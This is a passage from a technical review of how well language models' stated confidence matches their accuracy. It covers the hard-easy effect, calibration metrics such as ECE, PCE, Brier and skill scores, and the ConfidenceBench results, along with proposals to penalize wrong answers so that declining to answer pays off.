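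Marking each claim separately avoids this problem but creates others. Someone has to decide where one claim ends and the next begins, and the model has to give a confidence for each. A minor date would also count as much as the main point unless the researchers weight the claims. Santilli and colleagues limited their study to questions with a single answer partly because even people find it hard to judge correctness objectively in tasks such as summarization.

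Huang and colleagues propose a metric that works with graded correctness scores and needs no threshold. It measures whether higher confidence goes with higher average correctness, so the 10% of answers with the highest confidence should also be the 10% with the highest expected correctness. Graded scores suit long answers better than a single right-or-wrong mark, but the metric depends only on the order of the confidences, so it can't detect overconfidence.

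## Eleven models on hard and easy questions

Whether a model looks overconfident can depend on how hard the test is. The confidence stated by OpenAI's o3 was too high on Humanity's Last Exam and too low on school mathematics. The same pattern, known in psychology as the hard–easy effect, appeared across eleven models in a preregistered study that introduced a test called LifeEval. The researchers recorded their analysis plan before collecting the data, which left them less freedom to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

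### Six tests

The models came from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama families and date from 2024 and 2025. The researchers classed five as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They asked every model to reason briefly, answer, and give an honest estimate, from 0 to 1, of the chance that its answer was right. On multiple-choice tests, the model gave a probability for each option, and these had to add up to 1. On HaluEval, the prompt included an answer, and the model only estimated the probability that it was correct.

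The table shows the published results averaged over the eleven models, with the hardest tests first. For HaluEval, accuracy is the share of supplied answers that were right.

| Test | Content | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Judging a supplied answer | 52% | 69% | +17 |
| LifeEval | Predicting age at death | 53% | 61% | +7 |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles for law school applicants | 59% | 84% | +25 |
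| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| SAT-EN | Reading questions for college applicants | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| SciQ | Science exam questions | 96% | 91% | −5 |

Overall, the researchers report a mean confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%, so the models were overconfident by 9 points. This gap depends on the mix of tests. It would be 7 points if the six tests counted equally, and with only SciQ and SAT-EN, the researchers would have found underconfidence.

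LSAT-AR shows the effect within a single test, because it was hard for some models and easy for others. Seven models got fewer than half of the puzzles right and were overconfident by 26 to 55 points. The other four got at least 95% right and ranged from 15 points underconfident to 4 points overconfident.

The registered plan included comparing stated confidence with token probabilities on ECE and overconfidence. This comparison largely failed because a model that has just written "the answer should be C" gives the letter C a very high probability whether or not C is right. The researchers moved the comparison to an appendix. They also dropped 54 hedged replies, such as "maybe", because the plan had no rule for scoring them.

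### How LifeEval sets difficulty

A LifeEval question gives a person's sex and a minimum age, for example an American man who has lived at least 25 years. The model predicts his age at death and states its confidence that the prediction is within a given radius, in years, of the true age. There are four radii, the widest being 20 years, and a wider radius makes the question easier without changing its subject or format.

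The researchers scored each prediction with life tables from the US Social Security Administration. If 30% of men who reach 25 die at an age within the radius around the predicted age, the prediction scores 0.30. The registered plan was to mark each prediction right or wrong, but the researchers switched to the actuarial probability because it depends less on exactly where the range ends.

At the narrowest radius, the models' mean confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%, so they were overconfident by 24.6 points. At the widest, 20 years, they were underconfident by 11.5 points, with confidence at 80.5% and the probability at 92.0%. Between these radii, the actual probability rose by 82 points, but mean confidence rose by only 46.

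The reasoning models did much better on LifeEval. Their mean confidence was within a point of their mean score, while the other six models were overconfident by about 14 points. The correlation between stated confidence and actual probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the rest.

Remembering the life tables may have helped the models. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models under test, to check the replies for signs of this. It flagged strong signs in half or more of the replies from o3, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but almost none in those from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, whose ECE was also low, at 0.04 and 0.06. The hard–easy effect remained when the researchers kept only the replies without such signs.

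The advantage didn't carry over to every test. On LSAT-AR, the same two Claude models were overconfident by 39 and 26 points.

### Measures that keep the sign

ECE can't show the hard–easy effect because it takes the absolute value of each gap. DeepSeek V3 on SAT-EN and GPT-4o on HaluEval both had an ECE of 0.24, but DeepSeek V3 was underconfident by 22 points and GPT-4o was overconfident by 24.

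The signed mean gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, gives the direction but lets opposite errors cancel. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, use a measure between the two. Positive calibration error, or PCE, is ECE restricted to the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy:

PCE = Σ (n / N) × (mean confidence in bin − accuracy in bin), over overconfident bins only

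Overconfident bins add the same amount to ECE and to the mean gap. Underconfident bins add to ECE and subtract from the mean gap. Therefore

PCE = (ECE + mean gap) / 2

and anyone can work it out from a paper that reports accuracy, mean confidence and ECE. It comes to about 0.01 for DeepSeek V3 on SAT-EN and 0.24 for GPT-4o on HaluEval.

Suppose two models each answer 100 hard and 100 easy questions. Both are 15 points overconfident on the hard ones and 15 points underconfident on the easy ones.

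| | Confidence, hard / easy | Accuracy, hard / easy | Mean gap | ECE | PCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 65% / 80% | 50% / 95% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| Model B | 75% / 75% | 60% / 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mean gap is zero for both models A and B. ECE and PCE detect model A's calibration errors if its two confidence levels fall in different bins. They miss model B's completely because its confidence always equals its overall accuracy. Yet a user who asks model B only hard questions will find it overconfident. To detect this overconfidence, researchers have to group the questions by difficulty and calculate the gap in each group.

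PCE shares two weaknesses with ECE. Sampling noise usually keeps both above zero, even for a calibrated model. ECE can also fall merely because accuracy rises, which is partly why Ma and colleagues adopted PCE. But PCE can fall for the same reason, since the two metrics are equal when a model is overconfident in every bin.

### The statistical objection

Psychologists reported the hard–easy effect in people in the 1970s and later argued over how much of it was real. Critics objected that grouping and measurement can produce the effect even when nothing is wrong with the judgments.

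Sorting tests by observed accuracy can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, says 75% every time, and takes many equally hard tests of 100 questions. By luck, it will get 80 right on some tests and 70 on others. The tests with 80 right will look easy and show 5 points of underconfidence, while those with 70 right will look hard and show 5 points of overconfidence. A lucky score makes a test look easier and lowers the measured overconfidence, because both measures are calculated from observed accuracy.

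Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, derives the exact condition. Across a set of tests,

covariance(accuracy, overconfidence) = covariance(accuracy, confidence) − variance(accuracy)

The effect appears whenever this is negative, which happens when the standard deviation of mean confidence times its correlation with accuracy is smaller than the standard deviation of accuracy. Both judges who are perfectly calibrated on every question and judges who answer at random meet this condition. Merkle concludes that the effect can't be used to tell how good a judge is.

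Because confidence can't go below 0% or above 100%, errors in stated confidence also produce underconfidence near the top of the scale and overconfidence near the bottom. If a model's true chance of being right is 95% and its stated confidence errs by 10 points equally often in either direction, the two values would be 85% and 105%. The second is capped at 100%, so the average is 92.5%. At a true chance of 5%, the average is 7.5%.

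Random error also matters away from the limits. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, argued that it can make sound judgments look overconfident in one analysis and underconfident in another. Error inflates the stated confidence of many answers at the very high end, so accuracy there will be lower than the confidence suggests. *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* (2000) replied to this argument.

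In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) estimated how much of the effect in people these problems explain. They used general-knowledge questions with two options and a confidence scale from 50% to 100%. In 17 sets of results from their own laboratory, overconfidence fell by 6.3 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy. After they corrected for the scale limits and the double use of accuracy, it fell by 2.0 points, and the 95% interval included zero.

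The choice of questions also mattered. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 results from questions that researchers had selected with 35 from questions drawn at random from a defined domain, such as all the countries of the world. Mean confidence was 73% in both groups, but overconfidence was 9 points with selected questions and 1 point with random ones, probably because quiz writers favor questions with surprising answers. The filter for Humanity's Last Exam applied a far stronger selection of this kind.

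### Does LifeEval answer the objection?

LifeEval avoids most of this problem. The radius sets each question's difficulty before any model answers, so luck can't affect which questions count as hard or easy. The score is a probability from a life table instead of a count of right answers, so luck doesn't affect accuracy either.

The scale limits still apply, but their effect seems too small to explain the result. Juslin and colleagues estimated people's reporting error at a variance of 0.02, or a standard deviation of about 14 points. If models made normally distributed errors of that size, the cutoff at 0% would raise average confidence by about 2 points where the true chance is 9.6%, and the cutoff at 100% would lower it by about 2.5 points where the true chance is 92%. The observed gaps were 24.6 and 11.5 points. This calculation is rough because it treats all questions at a given radius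 as equally hard and uses an error estimated from people. Still, the error would have to be several times larger to produce the overconfidence at the narrow radius, and confidence that noisy would hardly reflect difficulty.

The comparison between the six tests is less protected against luck, because the researchers could rank the tests only by observed accuracy. But luck matters little when tests really differ in difficulty. If true accuracy varies between tests with a standard deviation of 20 points, and luck adds variation with a standard deviation of 4, a perfectly calibrated model's overconfidence would differ by less than 2 points between a test at 50% accuracy and one at 95%. The difference between LSAT-AR and SAT-EN was 38 points.

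BoolQ provides the strongest evidence that some of the overconfidence is real. At 82% accuracy, the scale limits should make a model look underconfident. Juslin and colleagues found no study in which people answered randomly drawn questions with accuracy above 75% and were significantly overconfident. Yet ten of the eleven models were overconfident on BoolQ, by 8 to 17 points. Wrong reference answers could account for part of this.

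Even if the objection is right, the models' confidence responds too weakly to difficulty. Juslin and colleagues regard such an effect as more genuine than the others but doubt that it points to a specific bias in thinking. The LifeEval researchers similarly attribute the hard–easy effect to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy. The cause makes little difference to a user, since a stated confidence of 34% is misleading either way when only 10% of the answers are correct.

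The size of the effect is less certain to carry over to other questions. LifeEval questions are hard because nobody can know when a given person will die, whereas a logic puzzle is hard because the model reasons badly. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment with a graduate economics exam, gives some evidence from ordinary problems. The models rated the very hardest tasks as hard, but on easier tasks their difficulty ratings barely tracked their success. Adding misleading information to a problem hurt performance most when the model had rated the original version easy.

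### Kimi K2 and the Dunning–Kruger effect

The Dunning–Kruger effect is the tendency of less competent people to overestimate their ability. Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, report a similar pattern in four models. Each model answered 1,500 questions from each of four tests, 24,000 trials in all, and rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Overconfidence | Largest possible overconfidence | Correlation of confidence with correctness |
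|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 99.5% | 0.185 | 18.6 | 19.1 | 0.011 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4% | 86.0% | 0.122 | 10.6 | 24.6 | 0.140 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9% | 97.9% | 0.272 | 27.0 | 29.1 | 0.175 |
| Kimi K2 | 23.3% | 95.7% | 0.726 | 72.4 | 76.7 | 0.104 |

Ghosh and Panday see an inverse relation between competence and overconfidence. Chance can't explain it, since 6,000 questions per model fix each accuracy to within about a percentage point. But three of the models stated nearly the same confidence, between 95.7% and 99.5%, while their accuracy differed by almost 58 points. When confidence is nearly constant and accuracy varies widely, the least accurate model necessarily has the largest gap between the two. This is the hard–easy effect in its most mechanical form, with accuracy varying across models instead of tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate model,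 was also the most overconfident relative to the maximum overconfidence its accuracy allowed.

The correlation between confidence and correctness was weak for Kimi K2, but it was close to zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model. This counts against the idea that weaker models' confidence is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The inverse relation also depends almost entirely on Kimi K2, whose accuracy is suspicious. It scored 6.6% on HellaSwag, where guessing among the four possible endings to a passage would give about 25%. A model that just lacked knowledge would not score so far below chance on 1,500 questions. The evaluation more likely failed to extract its answers correctly, which would also have inflated its ECE. Ghosh and Panday instead suggest that training rewarded confident answers.

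The paper's favorable reading of Claude Haiku 4.5 has a similar problem. The paper cites the high standard deviation of the model's confidence, 41.0, as a sign that it adjusts to the difficulty of the question. But the model's mean confidence is 86.0, and on a scale from 0 to 100, values with that mean can't have a standard deviation above 34.7. The 16.1 reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro is also impossible, since the limit at its mean is 7.1. Results on individual tests count against the reading too, as Claude Haiku 4.5 was more confident on trivia questions, where it stated 88% confidence and was right 46% of the time, than on HellaSwag, where it stated 74% and was right 83% of the time.

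## ConfidenceBench and ranking models by Brier score

ConfidenceBench, a July 2026 benchmark, ranks models by Brier score, which depends on both how often a model is right and how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 200 four-option multiple-choice questions, with 50 in each of four categories. Spatial questions describe a physical situation, such as a marble in a mug with a hole in the bottom. Mathematics questions need an exact calculation in several steps. Word-lookup questions ask for a particular word in a well-known book. Unknowable questions ask about things like the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The first author wrote all the questions and keeps them private, so they are unlikely to be in any model's training data, but outsiders can't check them.

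The prompt instructs models to answer with a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100 for the probability that the answer is correct, with 25 defined as a random guess. A refusal or unreadable reply counts as a random answer at 25% confidence. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered every question three times. A human volunteer also took the test once, with internet access and one minute per question.

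Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest Brier scores, both 0.103, followed by the volunteer with 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model (82.7%, against 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6), but Claude Opus 4.6 had a slightly lower Brier score before rounding. The researchers conclude that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated.

Five models did worse than what the paper calls the calibrated-random baseline. This is the expected score of someone who picks one of the four options at random and always states 25%:

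0.25 × (0.25 − 1)² + 0.75 × (0.25 − 0)² = 0.1875

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367.

### Why honesty gives the best Brier score

The Brier score is strictly proper, which means, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005) define the term in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, that only the forecaster's true belief gets the best expected score. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of c. The loss is (1 − c)² if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong, so

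expected loss = p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²
= p − 2pc + c²
= p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The last step adds and subtracts p². The stated confidence c doesn't affect the first term, and the second term is zero only if c = p. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected loss is 0.21 if the stated confidence is 70% and 0.30 if it is 100%.

Other plausible scores reward exaggerated confidence. If the score were the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, an answer with a 70% chance of being right would have an expected loss of 0.42 when stated at 70% confidence, but only 0.30 at 100%. *Confidence Bench*, a web page for an earlier version of ConfidenceBench with 100 questions, used a different scale. A right answer at full confidence earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 100. The human tester scored 397 and GPT-4o scored −2,038. If the points were proportional to confidence at other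 levels, the best strategy would have been to state full confidence whenever the chance of being right was above 91%, and the minimum otherwise.

The formula also shows that miscalibration can have little effect on the Brier score. Hoessly (2025) points out in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that a 10-point error in the reported probability adds 0.01 to the expected loss, whatever the true probability. If a model's chance of being right falls from 90% to 80% and its reported confidence falls to match, its expected loss rises by 0.07.

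An error of 10 points also raises the Brier score by the same amount in either direction. In one of Hoessly's simulations, perfect forecasts had a median Brier score of 0.166. Making every forecast 10 points too high raised it to 0.176, and so did making half of them 10 points too high and the other half 10 points too low. So the Brier score can't show whether a model is overconfident. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories.

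### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score of a whole test into three parts. Siegert gives a simple derivation in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level, averaged over the answers. It equals the square of the RMS calibration error, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution is the average squared difference between the accuracy at each confidence level and the overall accuracy. It is high if the confidence levels separate right answers from wrong ones. Uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy.

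In the example of a hundred questions, the model got 70% right at 90% confidence and 55% right at 60% confidence, for an overall accuracy of 64%:

reliability = 0.6 × (0.90 − 0.70)² + 0.4 × (0.60 − 0.55)² = 0.025
resolution = 0.6 × (0.70 − 0.64)² + 0.4 × (0.55 − 0.64)² = 0.0054
uncertainty = 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.2304

The Brier score is 0.025 − 0.0054 + 0.2304 = 0.25. Nearly all of it comes from the uncertainty term, 0.2304, which depends only on how many answers were right.

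Siegert shows that the first two parts are also differences between Brier scores. Replacing the model's two confidence levels with their accuracies, 70% and 55%, lowers the score from 0.25 to 0.225, and this drop of 0.025 is the reliability term. A constant forecast of 64% has a reliability and a resolution of zero, so it scores 0.2304. The recalibrated confidences score 0.0054 lower, and this difference is the resolution. If researchers group many confidences into bins, the three parts no longer add up exactly to the Brier score.

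The example model loses to this constant forecast because its reliability term is larger than its resolution. Brier also used a constant forecast for comparison in 1950. It rained in three of the ten periods in his sample. On today's scale, forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.21, while the actual forecasts scored 0.095, so they contained information about which periods would be wet.

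### Comparing each model with its own constant forecast

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) notes that the uncertainty term is the same for all models that forecast the same events. On ConfidenceBench, however, each model forecasts whether its own answer is right, so the term differs between models. A model that was right 95% of the time would score 0.0475 by giving 95% confidence for every answer, less than half the score of the current leaders.

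Hoessly warns against comparing Brier scores between populations for the same reason. In his simulations, a model of osteoporosis whose forecasts were 10 points too high had a better median score (0.064) than a perfect model of smoking (0.168), because few people in the data had osteoporosis.

The random baseline has a similar problem. Uncertainty is highest at 50% accuracy and falls on either side, so it is lower for a guesser who is right 25% of the time (0.1875) than for Claude Opus 4.1, which was right 67% of the time (0.220). Its Brier score of 0.191 was slightly worse than the baseline, but this doesn't mean that its confidence was useless, because the score was still better than 0.220. A model that was always wrong and always stated 0% confidence would get a perfect score of 0.

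A skill score compares each model with a constant forecast at its own accuracy:

skill score = 1 − Brier score / (a(1 − a))

A perfect forecaster has a skill score of 1, a constant forecast at the model's accuracy scores 0, and anything worse than that constant forecast scores below 0. ConfidenceBench reports accuracies, so readers can calculate the skill scores from its results.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Constant forecast | Skill score |
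|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.28 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 High | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.183 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.131 | 0.201 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.208 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 Low | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.188 | 0.25 |
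| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 | 0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.48 |

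Claude Opus 4.6 is still the best model, but Gemini 3.1 Pro falls from joint first to seventh of the fifteen. Much of Gemini's low Brier score came from answering correctly more often. The paper also reports a lower ECE for Claude Opus 4.6 (0.069) than for Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.086). The paper's conclusion about the most accurate model therefore holds, and more strongly than the two models' tied Brier scores of 0.103 suggest.

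The researchers also conclude that larger models are better calibrated. In the GPT-5 family, the Brier score improves from 0.133 for Nano to 0.117 for Standard, but the two models' skill scores are almost equal. Standard was more accurate, though its confidence was no more informative relative to that accuracy. The Claude models fit the claim better, since Opus 4.6 has a clearly higher skill score than Sonnet 4.6.

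Of the five models below the random baseline, only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than its own constant forecast. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did about as well as theirs, and the other two did slightly better.

### How far to trust the skill scores

A skill score does not reward accuracy itself, so someone choosing a model for its answers may still prefer Gemini 3.1 Pro. The constant forecast is also harder to beat than it looks, because it uses an accuracy known only after the test.

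On ConfidenceBench, models can raise their skill score just by recognizing the type of question. The volunteer got 88% of the mathematics questions right, 92% of the spatial ones, 56% of the word lookups and 28% of the unknowable ones. Forecasting the matching percentage for every question in a category would give a Brier score of 0.157, compared with 0.224 for always forecasting the average of 66%. Telling the categories apart therefore gives a skill score of 0.30, even without knowing which answers within a category are wrong.

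These category results don't match the volunteer's reported overall accuracy of 70.5%. With 50 questions in each category, they add up to 132 right answers, or 66%. At 66%, the volunteer's skill score would be 0.53 instead of 0.50.

It is also unclear whether the scores include refusals. The researchers say they scored refusals at 25% confidence because excluding them would make models that refuse hard questions look better, but the sample sizes in their results count only the other replies. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer 18.7% of the time. If the scores leave out refusals, including them would lower its accuracy to about 62% and raise its Brier score to 0.143. Its skill score would rise to 0.39, because a random answer at 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

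The paper's standard deviations, 0.006 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.012 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, measure how much scores varied between runs on the same 200 questions, but they don't measure how much the ranking would change with different questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), a study of forecasts on prediction markets, accounts for the choice of questions with a paired bootstrap, which gives an interval for the difference between two models' Brier scores on the questions both answered. Without such intervals, differences of 0.01 or 0.02 on ConfidenceBench are weak grounds for ranking one model above another.

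### A skill score with the same baseline for every model

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, computed skill scores for five models on 300 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Kalshi. The outcome was yes for 40% of the questions, so a constant forecast of 40% has a Brier score of 0.24. Only Claude Opus 4.5 beat this baseline, with a Brier score of 0.227 and a skill score of 0.057. GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, had a Brier score of 0.433 and a skill score of −0.799.

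GPT-5.2 probably got this result because it reported the wrong probability. The prompt required an answer and then the model's confidence that the outcome would be yes, but GPT-5.2 seems to have given its confidence in its own answer. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply that it answered "no" about 230 times, yet it gave a confidence below 50% only once. If it was reporting confidence in its own answer, a "no" given with 90% confidence was scored as a 90% chance of yes. Its mean confidence was 80% and its accuracy was 65%, so on this reading it was overconfident by 15 percentage points, much less than the reported ECE of 0.395 suggests.

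### Brier score or log score?

The log score is also strictly proper. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score. A wrong answer at 99.9% confidence gets a penalty of 6.9 under the log score, while the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

*The problem with the Brier score* argues that the Brier score is too lenient near certainty. If an event has a 10% chance of happening, a forecast of 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.10, which is better than the 0.1125 for a forecast of 25%, even though the 0% forecast rules the event out. Similarly, a language model whose answers are right 90% of the time scores better by stating 100% confidence than by stating 75%. Under the log score, stating 75% has an expected loss of 0.40, while stating 100% has an infinite expected loss.

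Whether this is a fault depends on the use. If a model is right 90% of the time, a stated confidence of 100% is off by 10 points and 75% is off by 15, so the Brier score penalizes 75% more. But if people stop checking answers when a model claims certainty, the smaller error may do more harm. The log score also distinguishes better between very high probabilities. A model that states 99.9% confidence but is right 99% of the time makes ten times as many errors as its stated confidence implies. This adds only 0.00008 to the expected Brier score, the same as a 0.9-point error anywhere else on the scale. It adds 0.014 to the expected log score, nearly 90 times as much as a 0.9-point error at 50%.

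The main argument for the Brier score is Lane's objection that a single answer can affect the log score so much. If one of 200 reference answers is wrong and a model gives the right answer at 99.9% confidence, the reference error adds about 0.005 to the model's Brier score and 0.035 to its log score.

The log score requires clipping stated confidence for answers at 100%, and the choice of cap can decide the ranking. Take two models that are both right 90% of the time, one always stating 100% and the other always 75%. With a cap of 99%, the first has a log score of 0.47 and the second 0.40, where lower is better. With a cap of 95%, the first improves to 0.35 and ranks higher. Clipping also means that the score is no longer strictly proper above the cap, because all probabilities there are scored the same. When a prompt asks for whole percentages, as ConfidenceBench does, 99.5% is a reasonable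 cap, because any higher probability rounds to 100. A wrong answer at 100% then scores 5.3.

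## An exam that lets the model decline to answer

ConfidenceBench scores a refusal as if the model had guessed at random with 25% confidence. Most benchmarks score it as a wrong answer, so guessing can't lower a model's score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this helps to explain why models state falsehoods with confidence. They propose that test instructions include the option to decline and the penalty for a wrong answer.

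The researchers argue that the falsehoods originate in pretraining. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from general patterns, so if 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear there only once, it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but developers compare models by accuracy, which rewards guessing. Of ten influential benchmarks the researchers examined, including Humanity's Last Exam, nine give no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth gives some, but its grading instructions could still rank that answer below a passable one that contains false statements.

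### Why answering pays only above the threshold

The exam states a threshold t between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The model should therefore answer if its chance of being right is above the threshold and decline if it is below.

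A wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75, and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but that would make answering worthwhile whenever the chance of being correct is above 67%.) At t = 0, there is no penalty for wrong answers, as in ordinary accuracy scoring.

In the example of a hundred questions, the model got 42 of 60 answers right at 90% confidence and 22 of 40 at 60%. Suppose it answers only when its confidence is above t. At t = 0.5, it answers everything and scores 64 − 36 = 28 points. At t = 0.75, it answers only the first 60 questions and scores 42 − 3 × 18 = −12, which is worse than the 0 it would get for leaving the whole exam blank.

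The penalty resembles the negative marking the SAT once used. Kalai and colleagues say that earlier research on language models also penalized errors but mostly didn't tell the model. They want the penalty stated in the prompt and included in the main benchmarks instead of in separate hallucination tests. Their term for the desired behavior is behavioral calibration. Researchers can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without asking the model for a confidence figure.

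### Four models on SimpleQA

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the idea on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They wanted to know which kind of scoring would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard, in which a model answers each question twice and judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it declines.

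The table shows each model's results before and after adding the safeguard. The shares of wrong answers follow from the published scores at penalties of 0 and 1.

| Model | Right, no penalty stated | Wrong, no penalty stated | Score, stated penalty of 0 | Score, stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
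| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard raised every model's score when there was a stated penalty. Without a stated penalty, it removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

The researchers changed the safeguard for the penalty of 0. Declining makes no sense when wrong answers aren't penalized, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead. The gain of one or two points at this penalty shows that a second attempt helps a little, but it doesn't measure the effect of declining.

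Without the safeguard, telling the models about a penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models adjusted too little, and at penalties of 3 and 9 all four had negative scores without the safeguard. A negative score means that the share of right answers among those given was below t, although the instructions said to answer only when confidence was above t. Kalai and colleagues interpret this as strong overconfidence. A model that ignored the instruction would get the same result, so the score alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

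A comparison of two smaller OpenAI models shows that the more accurate model can score lower when wrong answers are penalized. With no penalty stated, o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. On those results, GPT-5-mini scores higher at any threshold above about 8%. When the prompt told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini. Only about 9% of its additional answers were right, so declining those questions had been reasonable.

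### Objections and replies

The researchers acknowledge that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a chatbot something, so a test without one is closer to ordinary use. They reply that without a stated threshold, the model has to guess how heavily errors are penalized, and whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher depends on the penalty. If the prompt states the threshold, a single model can score best at every threshold, even if the chosen values are arbitrary.

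Another objection is that right, wrong and "I don't know" are too few categories. Misstating an elevator's capacity is more dangerous than guessing an acronym wrong, and a model can also hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask a question. Kalai and colleagues accept this and call their own scheme "a false trichotomy", but they consider it better than grading answers only as right or wrong.

*Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's web article about the research, argues that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer. Even a more accurate model will therefore sometimes need to decline. The article also argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, since a model can decline when it is unsure.

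Humanity's Last Exam already reports calibration error, but that metric doesn't measure how often a model gives false answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question wrongly at 0% confidence and have a calibration error of zero. A model that answered every question correctly at 0% confidence would have an error of 100%.

The experiment supports a narrower claim than the proposal's. Scoring with penalties favored one safeguard on one set of short questions, with default settings and a language model as grader. The experiment doesn't show that developers would change their models in response, or that a model that declines well under a stated penalty would also do so in conversation.

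### From one threshold to a Brier score

An exam with a single threshold uses little of the information in a model's confidence. At t = 0.75, for example, it treats 76% confidence the same as 99%. Averaging scores over many thresholds takes the full range of confidence levels into account.

Suppose a model states a confidence c and answers at every threshold up to c. Let w(t) be the weight given to threshold t. The average score is then

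right answer: ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt
wrong answer: −∫₀ᶜ w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt

With the weight w(t) = 2(1 − t), the factor 1 − t cancels in the second integral, which leaves

right answer: 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)²
wrong answer: −c² = 0 − c²

Each line equals a mark for correctness (1 or 0) minus the squared difference between confidence and outcome. Over a whole test, the average is accuracy minus the Brier score. The example model gets 0.64 − 0.25 = 0.39.

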